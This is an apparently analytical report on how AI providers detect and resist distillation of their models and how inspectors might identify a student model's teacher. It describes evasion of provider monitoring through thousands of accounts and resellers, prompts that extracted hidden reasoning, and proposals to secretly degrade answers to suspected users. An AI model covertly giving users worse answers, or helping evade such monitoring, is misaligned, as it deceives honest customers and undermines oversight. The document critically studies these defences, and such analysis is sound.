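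No public source describes the ministry's case, in which a state secretly trains a powerful military model on the answers of a company's model. The papers that Reuters and Cheung collected come from researchers who chose to publish. Cheung estimates that such work is published one to two years after it is done, so the teacher models in these papers mostly date from 2023 and 2024. A ministry that wanted secrecy would not publish a paper, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none exists.

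## What rate limits and usage monitoring can detect

The ministry can keep its student model secret, but it can't train the model without sending the provider a great many queries. The provider's records are therefore the most likely place to notice the project while it is under way. A provider can look for distillers among its customers and make its answers less useful for training, but nearly all of these measures also have drawbacks for ordinary customers.

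### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests, or how many tokens, one account can use in a given period. Providers impose limits mainly to share out a scarce supply of chips. A limit responds only to the volume on each account, so a distiller with enough accounts never reaches it. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 came to 16 million exchanges over about 24,000 accounts:

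$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000}{24{,}000} \approx 670 \text{ exchanges per account}$$

If the campaigns lasted three months, which is an assumption, each account averaged about 7 exchanges a day. Someone using a chatbot to tidy up emails can make that many in a morning. Counting tokens helps a little, because 7 exchanges at Lambert's rate use 70,000 to 185,000 tokens, which is a lot for a casual user but not for a programmer with a coding agent.

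The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic told a US Senate committee in June 2026 that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. As in the first case, the average per account was low, at about 1,160 exchanges, or 13 a day over three months.

Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges. Each account would have averaged 126 exchanges a day if there were 300 accounts, or 38 if there were a thousand. Some accounts must have been much busier than average.

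Suppose the ministry wants 5 million answers in three months, or about 56,000 a day. With a limit of 100 requests a day per account, it needs about 560 accounts. If the provider cuts the limit to 7 a day, the ministry needs about 8,000, and honest customers are also locked out for the rest of the day after seven requests. One of the proxy resellers that Anthropic described was running more than 20,000 accounts at once, so 8,000 is within reach. The lower limit would barely affect a smaller project. Google reported a campaign that Lawfare puts at 100,000 queries, which 150 accounts could send at the average rate above. Muennighoff and colleagues needed fewer than 60,000 answers for *s1*, which would take about 90 accounts at the same rate.

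Rate limits raise the distiller's costs, and trying to save money can leave traces. A subscription has a flat price, so each answer costs least when the account is used to its maximum. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore advise providers to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage and for single subscriptions with the throughput of a large company. The same advisory lists round-the-clock use with no idle periods, according to Help Net Security. These are sensible signs to look for, though a programmer who leaves an agent running overnight produces a similar pattern.

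Tight limits annoy paying customers. *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service* (Varona, 2026) reports a proposed class action in California over Anthropic's usage limits. One subscriber alleges that the company owes its customers for reduced access and for decisions that degraded the product. The claims are untested and don't concern distillation, but a provider that tightened its limits to stop distillers could expect similar complaints.

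### Customer verification

Verification means checking who the customer is and, if it is a company, who owns it. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. The checks burden honest students and small firms, who have to produce documents and wait.

A provider that checks an account holder's identity learns little about who will use the answers. A proxy reseller can pass the check with its own genuine papers or those of people in whose names it opens accounts, and the provider then sees the reseller rather than its customers. Those customers may not know whose model they are using either. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that queries to Moonshot's Kimi models ended up at Claude.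 One of them, which Anthropic linked to the People's Liberation Army, was a request for an analysis of closed-circuit television surveillance. If the claim is right, the person who sent it had asked Moonshot, and at least one company stood between that person and Anthropic.

Companies can buy access through subsidiaries without false documents. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but US export controls on AI did not cover the subsidiaries, so the sales were lawful.

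Providers differ in whom they serve. Google permits use in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections, though in June 2026 it suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic, the strictest of the three, doesn't sell to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A ministry that one provider turns away might therefore get access to another's models through a company the ministry owns.

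The Atlantic Council recommends disclosure of ownership throughout the chain of resellers and business customers. It draws on the spyware trade, where vendors set up subsidiaries in new countries whenever one country tightened its controls. Disclosure would make it riskier for the ministry to use a front company, but would make no difference in the customer version of the example, where the provider has accepted the ministry as a customer under its real name.

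### Classifiers and false alarms

A behavioural classifier is software that estimates how likely requests are to be part of a distillation campaign. Anthropic says its classifiers look for attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning, among other things. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes some crude examples from Anthropic's September report on misuse, in which users presented the prompt as a debugging session and asked Claude to repeat its earlier reasoning word for word.

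*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) states that a distillation query looks the same to a provider as a legitimate one, which is roughly true of single queries. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A classifier therefore has to look for patterns across queries, such as high volume in a few subjects, repetitive wording and material useful for training.

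Monitoring usage patterns can miss distillers and flag honest customers. Tom's Hardware reports that some distillers sent Claude the prompts of their own users, which would be as varied as anyone else's. An honest company testing a model before buying it, or labelling a million customer complaints, sends many repetitive requests.

The main difficulty is that distillers are rare. Let b be the share of accounts that belong to distillers, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of honest accounts that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged account really belongs to a distiller is

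$$P = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose the provider has 10 million accounts and the classifier catches 90% of distillers' accounts. Both numbers are invented, and 90% is generous.

| Distillers' accounts | Honest accounts flagged by mistake | Distillers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 1% | 21,600 | 99,760 | 18% |
| 24,000 | 0.1% | 21,600 | 9,976 | 68% |
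| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.9 on average | 10,000 | 0.01% |

With a 1% error rate, which would be good for many purposes, more than four in five flags are wrong. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% makes most flags correct when 24,000 accounts are distilling, but not when only the ministry's thousand accounts are. The last row shows the customer version, in which the ministry uses one account in its own name. Nobody could find that account by reviewing 10,000 flags without some other reason to suspect it.

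Anthropic now reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its two-stage classifier, according to The Tribune, which doesn't specify whether that means 0.1% of accounts or of requests. If it means requests, an honest customer who makes 670 requests in three months, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has a 49% chance of at least one, so a provider shouldn't act on a single flag. Waiting for ten flags would protect honest customers who are flagged only by chance, since they would almost never collect that many, and would still catch a distiller's account, which would have hundreds. It would not protect honest customers whose work resembles distillation, because the classifier wrongly flags them repeatedly.

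Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that the company's new methods together reduce the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The methods include the classifier, bans and usage caps for persistent offenders, and controls on moving reasoning between accounts. The company also says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks, which suggests that it takes the problem seriously.

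The 90 to 99% reduction is Anthropic's own early estimate, and a company can measure only the harvesting it knows about. If half the harvesting had always gone unnoticed, a 95% cut in the detected half would reduce the total by less than half. The remaining exchanges may also be enough for some purposes. A 90% cut in 16 million exchanges leaves 1.6 million, twice the number of samples that DeepSeek used to train its distilled models. A 99% cut leaves 160,000, more than twice what Muennighoff and colleagues collected. The loss would hurt the ministry much more if the missing exchanges were the ones containing reasoning.

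Monitoring has the same limits for other kinds of AI services. *RAPID* (2026), a paper on image generators, treats anomaly detection as useful for deciding which cases to look at first but insufficient to prevent distillation.

### Links between accounts and between companies

A provider can detect more by linking related accounts than by examining each one individually. A thousand accounts that share a few payment cards and send requests at the same times are much more suspicious as a group than any one of them. Linking also eases the base-rate problem, because the provider has a few hundred clusters to investigate instead of 10,000 accounts. Anthropic's attributions to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax rest mostly on links of this kind rather than on any single account's behavior.

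Innocent accounts also form clusters, since students at a university share a network and employees of a company share a payment card. Resellers are the hardest case because they mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If a provider bans a reseller's whole network, it cuts off those customers and the reseller opens new accounts, but if it does nothing, the distillation continues. According to Help Net Security, operators also strip identifying information from requests and use central systems to route traffic among APIs, cloud companies and other services based on availability and quotas.

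Because distillers spread their requests over several companies, each company sees only part of a campaign. The NSA, CISA and FBI want model developers, cloud companies and API resellers to share information such as IP addresses, domains, query volumes and timing. Anthropic was already sharing such indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities in February. In its April 2026 memo, the White House promised that the government would tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International.

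Sharing works only among the companies that take part. A Chinese provider is unlikely to send its customer records to an American agency, and the reverse is at least as unlikely. Sharing also makes mistakes worse for the customer. A customer wrongly flagged by one provider can open an account with another, but if providers share the flag, every one of them may turn the customer away, and the customer may never find out which one made the mistake.

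### Hidden reasoning

Chains of thought are the most valuable training material a provider has, so several providers no longer show them in full. Hiding the reasoning has a great advantage over using a classifier, because the provider doesn't have to judge who is a distiller. But it also prevents honest customers from checking how the model arrived at its answer.

When a customer has a long conversation with Claude through the API, the API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks that the customer can't read. The customer's software sends the blocks back with the next message so that Claude can continue from where it left off. But Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation.

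With a change Anthropic calls preserved thinking, the API checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the API returns an error, or the developer can choose to have it drop the block and let the model continue without its earlier reasoning. The check applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and three smaller models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On most of these models, a block also works only for the account that created it or a linked account, which makes it harder for a distiller to move its collection to new accounts after a ban.

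Honest developers had been editing conversations for good reasons, most often to shorten a long one by replacing old messages with a summary. Their software now has to do this in a way Anthropic supports. Dropping the blocks instead can use significantly more output tokens, which the customer pays for.

Preserved thinking blocks one way of getting the reasoning. It has no effect on final answers, which are all a distiller needs to train a student model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. It also would not matter in the domestic version, where the provider could give the ministry the reasoning.

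### Visible and hidden changes to answers

A provider that suspects a customer of distillation can also give that customer worse answers. A customer who is told about this can complain. If the provider does it secretly, a distiller may keep paying for poor training data, but an honest customer flagged by mistake will also keep paying for worse answers.

Accounts of Anthropic's public row over secrecy in June 2026 easily confuse two policies. The system card for Claude Fable 5 described safeguards against requests concerning cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and distillation. These were visible to the user, and the service fell back to a different model. Hidden safeguards applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the software that pretrains them. According to the passage reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *If Claude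 Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on these requests without telling anyone, by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals or making small changes to its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers objected loudly, and Anthropic reversed the policy within days. Hiding such a safeguard is reasonable in one respect, because people can vary a request until it gets past a visible block, but a slightly worse answer gives them little to go on. However, an honest researcher who gets a worse answer can't tell whether it came from a safeguard or an ordinary mistake by the model. The researcher then has nothing to report, so the provider never learns which of its suspicions were wrong.

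Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillation without telling the users. According to Help Net Security, providers can limit the depth of reasoning, reach correct results by varying routes, make the style inconsistent, or send suspects to a weaker model. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers with no way of knowing. In the second row of the base-rate table, that would be nearly 10,000 people. Distillers would be better placed to notice, since the agencies say they have sophisticated tests for detecting such countermeasures.

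The agencies sensibly make one exception in their advice, which is that companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model's behaviour changes. An agency testing a declared model would send it thousands of systematic prompts on dangerous subjects, much as a distiller would. Without a warning, the agency could easily test the degraded version and conclude that the model was less capable than it is.

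### How much altered answers hurt a student

Some methods try to avoid the choice between honest customers and distillers, by giving everybody answers that are good to read and bad to learn from. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) states the aim as a pair of conditions. Write S for the student and T for the teacher, with a subscript R when a provider has rewritten the answers:

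$$\text{Acc}(S_{\text{clean}}) - \text{Acc}(S_R) > \delta \qquad\qquad \text{Acc}(T) - \text{Acc}(T_R) \le \epsilon$$

Here Acc is accuracy on a test, δ is large and ε is small. The student should lose a lot of accuracy, and the teacher's users should lose very little.

Jiang measured both for nine simple defences. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 of the teacher's answers to maths, programming and general requests. These are the results for four of the defences on 500 competition maths problems, with the teacher's losses calculated from Jiang's percentages.

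| What the provider did to the answers | Student's score | Student's loss, in points | Teacher's loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | | |
| Paraphrased them as freely as possible | 69.4% | −1.6 (a gain) | 6.2 |
| Replaced 30% with plausible wrong ones | 66.6% | 1.2 | 18.4 |
| Cut them off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 3.4 | 10.2 |
| Removed the working | 31.4% | 36.4 | 65.8 |

Under the nine defences, the student's programming score stayed between 89.0% and 93.9%, compared with 91.5% with no defence. Paraphrasing cut the teacher's own programming score by around a tenth. Wrong answers made the student somewhat worse at conversation, but in every case the provider's own users lost more than the student did.

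The last row of the table may be misleading. Deleting the reasoning from a finished answer should not change the result, yet the teacher's score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang attributes the fall to the missing reasoning. It seems at least as likely that the software often deleted the result too. If so, the student learned from many broken examples, and the fall in its score is also exaggerated. A commercial provider that hides its model's reasoning still gives customers a complete answer, so they should see a much smaller fall than Jiang did.

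The experiment also tested only one pair of models, both from Alibaba, and the student was already capable before distillation. If distillation adds little to a student's ability, a defence can't reduce that ability by much. On the other hand, Jiang's distiller was naive, asking each question once and training on the answers without checking them for errors.

Other researchers report better results with alterations designed specifically to mislead a student. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), presented as a proof of concept, changes the probabilities from which the teacher draws its words. *DOGe* (2025) retrains only the teacher's final layer, and reports that students got significantly worse while the teacher stayed as good or improved. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (November 2026) uses a simpler method, which is to give the teacher instructions. One instruction has the teacher begin by analysing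 an unrelated subject, such as cookery or marine biology, then dismiss it and solve the real problem correctly.

These findings conflict with Jiang's less than they seem to. Jiang's paraphraser rewrote answers without regard to what a student would learn from them, and Jiang presents its failure as an observation about one setting, not as proof that harmless rewriting can never work. But the published results probably overstate how well the newer defences work, by an amount that nobody has measured well. *The Distillation Game* points out that researchers usually test a defence against a distiller that trains equally on everything it receives, whereas a real one can filter the data or concentrate on the most useful examples. A ministry with competent engineers would notice that its student model was getting worse and try something else.

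The advisory also suggests differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to outputs to limit how much anyone can learn from them. The agencies acknowledge that stronger protection can make the model less accurate and useful. Jiang thinks text would require too much noise for this to be practical.

### Answers that don't come from the provider

Every tool so far depends on the distiller, or somebody acting for it, querying the provider. A distiller can also buy other people's conversations. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought logs from services that run on Western models. The provider sees nothing unusual, because real people asked the questions at a human pace and for their own reasons. Buying logs is less efficient than choosing the questions, but with enough logs the buyer can pick out the useful part, much as Muennighoff and colleagues did with their own collection.

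Rate limits and usage monitoring also can't detect distillation from an open-weight model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own chips, because the provider has no account to limit and no usage log to check. The Chinese company Moonshot allegedly distilled OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, and Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

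The chips are not much of an obstacle. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, so producing the 32 billion tokens assumed for the ministry's run would take

$$2 \times (3.2\times10^{10}) \times (3.2\times10^{10}) \approx 2\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak would finish in under four days. Generating text is usually less efficient, but even at a quarter of that speed it would take only about two weeks. The ministry could produce the answers and train the student on the same 16 chips, the most it could keep undeclared under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It would also have the teacher's full probabilities, which an API customer doesn't get.

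If no open-weight teacher is good enough for the ministry's purpose, the ministry still needs a closed model's API or a published student of that model. Provider-side monitoring can therefore protect, at best, the capability gap between the strongest closed model and the strongest open one.

### What an inspector could learn from a provider's log

If the provider hands its records to the agency, a good log would contain the name on each account, the payments, the network addresses, the time and length of every exchange, and the text of the prompts and answers. Such a log is easy to store. At about four bytes per token, the ministry's 32 billion tokens take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap laptop. The obstacle is privacy, because the same log would contain medical questions, legal advice and company secrets from millions of people who had nothing to do with the ministry. If the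 provider deletes its customers' text promptly, as many of them would like, the inspector has only names and totals.

An inspector with the full log could establish who held the accounts, how many questions they sent and on what subjects. If the accounts had asked for worked solutions to 5 million chemistry questions, the inspector would have good reason to ask the account holder why.

The log would not show that anybody had trained a model, because training happens later, on other machines. Someone who wanted to test the teacher model, build a search index or write a textbook could collect the same answers, and a distiller might collect them and then abandon the project. Anthropic could match MiniMax's traffic to a particular model partly because MiniMax published its product plans and was going to release the model. A ministry would not publish its plans or release its model.

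How useful the names are depends on how the ministry got its answers. In the unauthorised version, the log may contain only the names of a reseller and the people who lent it their identities. In the customer version, the ministry's name is on every request, but the provider has no particular reason to search for it, and the ministry can say that it was using a service it had paid for. In the domestic version, the provider knows exactly what it supplied and why, but any log is held by a company that was helping the ministry and is under the authority of the state that trained the student.

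## Identifying a student's teacher from the student itself

A provider's log can show that the ministry collected answers, but not that it trained a model on them. Any evidence of training must come from the student. Researchers have proposed several ways to identify a model's teacher by examining the model itself, but all of them face the same rival explanation, that the developer never queried the teacher and picked up its text by scraping the web.

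### Style and shared mistakes

An inspector's simplest approach is to train a classifier to tell several companies' models apart and then run it on the suspect model's answers. Copyleaks (2025), which sells software for detecting AI-written text, did this and announced that 74.2% of DeepSeek-R1's texts matched OpenAI's style. According to Digital Journal, it used three classifiers, each trained on text from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models, and counted a match only when all three agreed. Copyleaks claimed a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

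That rate measures how often the classifiers attribute a text to the wrong model, not how often a developer that never queried OpenAI ends up with a model that writes like OpenAI's. *Did DeepSeek-R1 Train on OpenAI's Model?* (Aimuengheuwa, 2025) reports that the same analysis rated Microsoft's Phi-4 as 99.3% independent. But according to *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft designed Phi-4 to learn from GPT's output. If so, the analysis wrongly rated a student of GPT as independent.

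Lee and colleagues also tried to measure distillation in named commercial models, by having a judge model grade from 1 to 5 how closely each model's answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.17, close to the 4.24 of another version of GPT-4o, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.63. They took high scores as a sign of distillation, but their scores on a set of maths problems, which cover some models whose teacher is publicly known, make that hard to accept.

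| Model | Compared with | Score | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1-preview | 4.68 | DeepSeek denies copying OpenAI's reasoning |
| A later version of o1 | o1-preview | 4.50 | same developer |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.77 | a student of R1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | 3.73 | Lee and colleagues rate its distillation as low |
| Llama 8B, distilled from R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.24 | a student of R1 |

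The two confirmed students resembled their teacher about as much as Llama 3.1 resembled GPT-4o, or less. R1 resembled o1-preview more than a later version of o1 did. Such a score may measure similarity well enough, but it is poor at distinguishing students from unrelated models. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, argue that similarity scores can't support enforcement in any case, because they come without an error rate for a particular teacher and suspected student.

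Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared style. Unrelated models can agree on a correct answer because it is correct, but they are less likely to pick the same wrong one. Suppose two models both fail the same 300 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. If they chose among the wrong options at random, they would agree on about 100. Agreement on 180 would not by itself show that one model was distilled from the other, because models trained on the same web pages learn the same misconceptions. An inspector would need to know how often unrelated models agree on wrong answers, and it is getting difficult to find models that are certainly unrelated.

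### Models that name another company's product

A student sometimes calls itself by its teacher's name. Lee and colleagues tested for this with 50 prompts about who had made the model, using software to rewrite them until they got past the model's training about its own identity. DeepSeek-V3 falsely claimed to be another known model in 25% of replies, and R1 in 29%. When they counted only replies that brought up such a name unprompted, the figures fell to 7% and 5%. In the most suggestive result, about a third of Qwen-Max's false claims referred to Claude, and the model tended to refuse to play a role and then introduce itself as Claude, much as Claude does.

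A developer can easily train a model to stop claiming a false identity. Qwen2.5 72B claimed one in 21% of replies as a base model and in none after Alibaba's instruction training. Phi-4 mostly named Microsoft as its maker. The ministry would surely train its student to give a different name or no name.

The name is also weak evidence when it does appear. Llama 3.1 70B, which Lee and colleagues consider fairly independent, had a rate of 29% as a base model, higher than that of any Qwen model they tested. Base models learn mostly from web text, which includes ChatGPT conversations that people have posted. Some prompts also encouraged role-play, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation. Some models invented products such as "PersonGPT".

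### Whether two models have a common origin

A trained model's weights keep a trace of the random weights it started from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares the weights of two models to test whether they began from the same random start. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models, the test found every related pair, and it still worked after one of the models had been fine-tuned for a long time. On the ministry's student, it would identify the public base model that the ministry downloaded but not the teacher, because the student has none of the teacher's weights.

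*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that works without the suspect model's weights but requires knowing the order of the provider model's training data. It can also require a large amount of text from the suspect. Because providers are reluctant to publish their training data, the paper proposes that they disclose only part of the order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles. A student trained only on the provider's answers would probably carry little trace of that order.

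*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents a method for detecting distillation from the student's weights and a list of possible teachers. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), Rawat, Chen and colleagues classify it as work on image models, so its success may not carry over to text models.

### What changed during training

Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. They put public questions to each candidate teacher and keep the answers. They then measure how badly the suspect predicts each teacher's text, as an average loss per token, and do the same for the earlier version. The score for teacher k is the improvement:

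$$\text{score}_k = \ell_{\text{earlier}}(k) - \ell_{\text{suspect}}(k)$$

In an invented example, the loss on teacher A's text falls from 0.90 in the earlier version to 0.60 in the suspect, and the loss on teacher B's text falls from 0.50 to 0.45. The suspect predicts B's text better, but only because B's prose is more predictable. Subtracting the suspect's loss from the earlier version's gives a score of 0.30 for A and 0.05 for B, so A is more likely to be the teacher. The subtraction also removes the effect of any contamination that both versions share.

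The tests used 19 small students trained in-house, mostly on about 1,000 answers each. The score identified the right teacher out of four for all 19, and in a separate experiment 32 answers were enough. Ranking the teachers by raw loss failed for every student of two of the three teachers. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven published models known to have learned from it.

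Picking a teacher from a list is easier than deciding whether the real one is on it. To decide whether it was, Rawat and colleagues required the leading candidate to beat the second by a minimum margin. When they set the margin using all the teachers, they identified the teachers of 13 of the 19 students and named no teacher wrongly. When they set it without a student's real teacher and also left that teacher off the list, they named a wrong teacher in 5 of 19 cases. An agency would often face the second situation, because it can't calibrate the test on a teacher it hasn't thought of.

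The test also depends heavily on the teacher's written reasoning. When R1's reasoning was removed, leaving only its final answers, the test identified none of R1's students. It detected only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3, which produces no written reasoning and so is the closest match to a provider that hides its reasoning.

Rawat and colleagues then tested three models of disputed origin. Alibaba's QwQ-32B seemed to have moved towards DeepSeek-R1 since its preview version, and the timing fits, since R1 came out between the two. OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top among R1's possible teachers. But the earlier version in that comparison was a much older and smaller DeepSeek model, so the score also reflects other changes between the two, such as newer web text.

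A second test for o1 uses the model's unusually frequent use of characters outside the basic keyboard set. Four students trained on o1's text showed gaps of 0.057 to 0.073 on this measure, and unrelated models showed 0.037 or less. R1's gap was 0.937, about thirteen times the largest gap among those four students. This is so far outside the range used to check the test that it may be due more to the poor comparison model than to o1.

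The third case was GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open-weight model. The most likely teachers were DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview when GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, was used as the earlier version. OpenAI might have trained on Chinese models' answers, but it is at least as plausible that all three resemble o1. Similarity between two models doesn't show which learned from the other, or whether both learned from a third. These results, which Rawat and colleagues call preliminary, are too weak to support an accusation against anyone.

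### Text that never reached the web

To rule out the web as the source, an inspector can use answers that only the distiller received. This requires the provider's logs. Chen and Du propose a test for that situation, which works as follows:

1. Take the questions that the suspect's developer sent, and the teacher's reasoning on each.
2. Train one group of models on that reasoning and another group on ordinary reference answers to the same questions.
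3. Measure how well every model, including the suspect, predicts the teacher's reasoning.
4. Count how many models in the second group predict it at least as well as the suspect does.

If the second group has M models and k of them do at least as well, then

$$p = \frac{1+k}{M+1}$$

The p-value estimates how often an independent model would show as much evidence of distillation as the suspect. Chen and Du tested 50 students and 50 independent models on 500 questions, with a small Qwen model as teacher and students built on Llama. Single answers barely distinguished students from independent models, but over all 500 the test identified every student and flagged no independent models. With 50 independent models, the p-value can't go below 1/51, or about 0.02. An agency that screened 200 innocent models at that level would wrongly flag about four. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 independent models.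 If each had to match a run the size of the ministry's, at about $13,000, they would cost about $13 million in total.

The comparison group also makes the test look stronger than it is, because its models learned from reference answers and never from another AI's reasoning. The test might wrongly flag a developer that had distilled a different model or scraped another model's published reasoning. Chen and Du also assume that the suspect's developer used the same training procedure as the inspector. Paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning before training weakened the signal, though their test still flagged those students.

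### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can make detection easier by marking its text in advance. In the best-known scheme, software uses a secret key and the last two or so tokens to choose a "green" part of the vocabulary, say a quarter of it, and raises the probability of those tokens. The green list changes at every step, so readers notice little, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and find more of them than chance would produce.

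Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a student trained on such text picks up a faint preference for the same tokens. Let N be the number of tokens scored, G the number that are green and γ the green share of the vocabulary. If the student never saw the marked text, G should be close to γN, and the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

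With γ = 0.25 and 10,000 tokens, an unmarked student should produce about 2,500 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 43. If the suspect produces 2,600, or 26%, then z = 2.3 and the p-value is about 0.01, which is only suggestive. If 26% of 225,000 tokens are green, z is 11 and chance is no longer a serious explanation. The inspector needs a lot of text because the excess is only one percentage point.

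Sander and colleagues used one Llama model to generate 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, then trained an older Llama model on them, varying the share of watermarked data. The result depended on what the provider could see.

| What the provider has | With the student's probabilities | With the student's answers only |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the text it gave the student's developer | p below 10^-30 with 1% marked | p below 10^-10 with 1% marked |
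| No such record | p below 10^-5 with 5% marked | p below 10^-5 needs about 10% marked |

False alarms occur easily because inspectors prompt the suspected model with watermarked text to bring out the trace, and a model that merely repeats part of its prompt then appears to have been trained on such text. Before Sander and colleagues excluded repeats, students that had not been trained on watermarked text gave p-values below 10^-30 in the answers-only test. Afterwards their average p-value was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such models.

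Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, designed a watermark to catch distillers. They use a small stand-in for the unknown student and favour green tokens to which the stand-in already assigns high probability, since a student learns those most easily. They trained 100 students on marked answers to school arithmetic problems and 100 on unmarked ones. With access to answers only, and a student unlike the stand-in, they caught 55% of the marked students, compared with 24% for the older scheme, at a threshold that produced no false positives. With only 100 unmarked students, the true false-positive rate could still be up to about 3%.

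In that comparison, the teacher solved 67% of the problems with this mark and about 80% with a lighter one, and no provider would impose such a loss on all its customers. Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only traffic they already suspect, so if the ministry's accounts look ordinary, its data may contain no marked text. They also found that the trace weakens as the marked share of the training data falls.

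Further training weakens the trace too. In 2023, *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* reported that students lose a learned watermark when fine-tuned on normal text. Sander and colleagues found a smaller effect: a second round of training on human writing raised the p-value from about 10^-15 to 10^-8. That is still strong evidence, but 10% of their student's initial training data was marked. A ministry could also mix several teachers' answers or have another model rewrite them. Rawat and colleagues couldn't establish whether their method would then identify the original teacher, the rewriter or neither.

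A watermark also can't rule out the web as the source of a trace. If a provider marks all its text, some of it will end up online, and a developer that scrapes it will acquire the trace innocently. A separate key for suspected accounts would help, because text marked with that key should be rare elsewhere. The agency would also have to trust whoever holds the key. The 2023 paper warns that an adversary who learns a watermark can imitate it and damage its owner's reputation. An adversary could use the same method to plant evidence against a rival.

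Scott Bessent's claim that many Chinese models carry American watermarks could be right, but nobody can assess it without knowing which scheme the government tested, how much text it scored, and how many models it checked. Watermarks also can't trace distillation that happened before they were added. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that methods for detecting distillation often depend on a mark the owner added beforehand, so they can't identify the teacher of a student trained on unmarked text.

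### What the agency would need from the ministry

| Test | Needed from the student | Needed from others | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | answers | answers from candidate teachers | a resemblance |
| Naming itself | answers to many prompts | nothing | another model's text somewhere in the training data |
| Common starting weights | weights | the other model's weights | a shared base model |
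| Comparison with an earlier version | probabilities | the earlier version and the teachers' text, preferably with reasoning | a shift towards one teacher |
| Comparison with models trained for the test | probabilities, or its next word at each point in a given text | provider's logs and dozens of new models | training on logged answers |
| Watermark | probabilities, or hundreds of thousands of tokens of its answers | the secret key, and a mark added in advance | training on marked text |

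Every method in the table requires something from the student, and the ministry's student is secret. The agency might find a document that the student wrote, but if it had 5,000 tokens and 26% of them were green, z would be 1.6 and the p-value about 0.05. That estimate is optimistic because the trace is strongest in answers to prompts that the inspector has chosen to detect it. When Sander and colleagues had only their suspect's answers, they sent it about 10,000 prompts.

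If a treaty gave inspectors access to the student's weights, they could combine two of the tests. Comparing starting weights would identify the public base model, which they could then use as the earlier version in Rawat and colleagues' method. This comparison would be cleaner than the one Rawat and colleagues made for DeepSeek-R1, because the student's own base model was trained on the same older web text, and the subtraction would remove that text's influence. The combined test works only if the ministry began with a published model.

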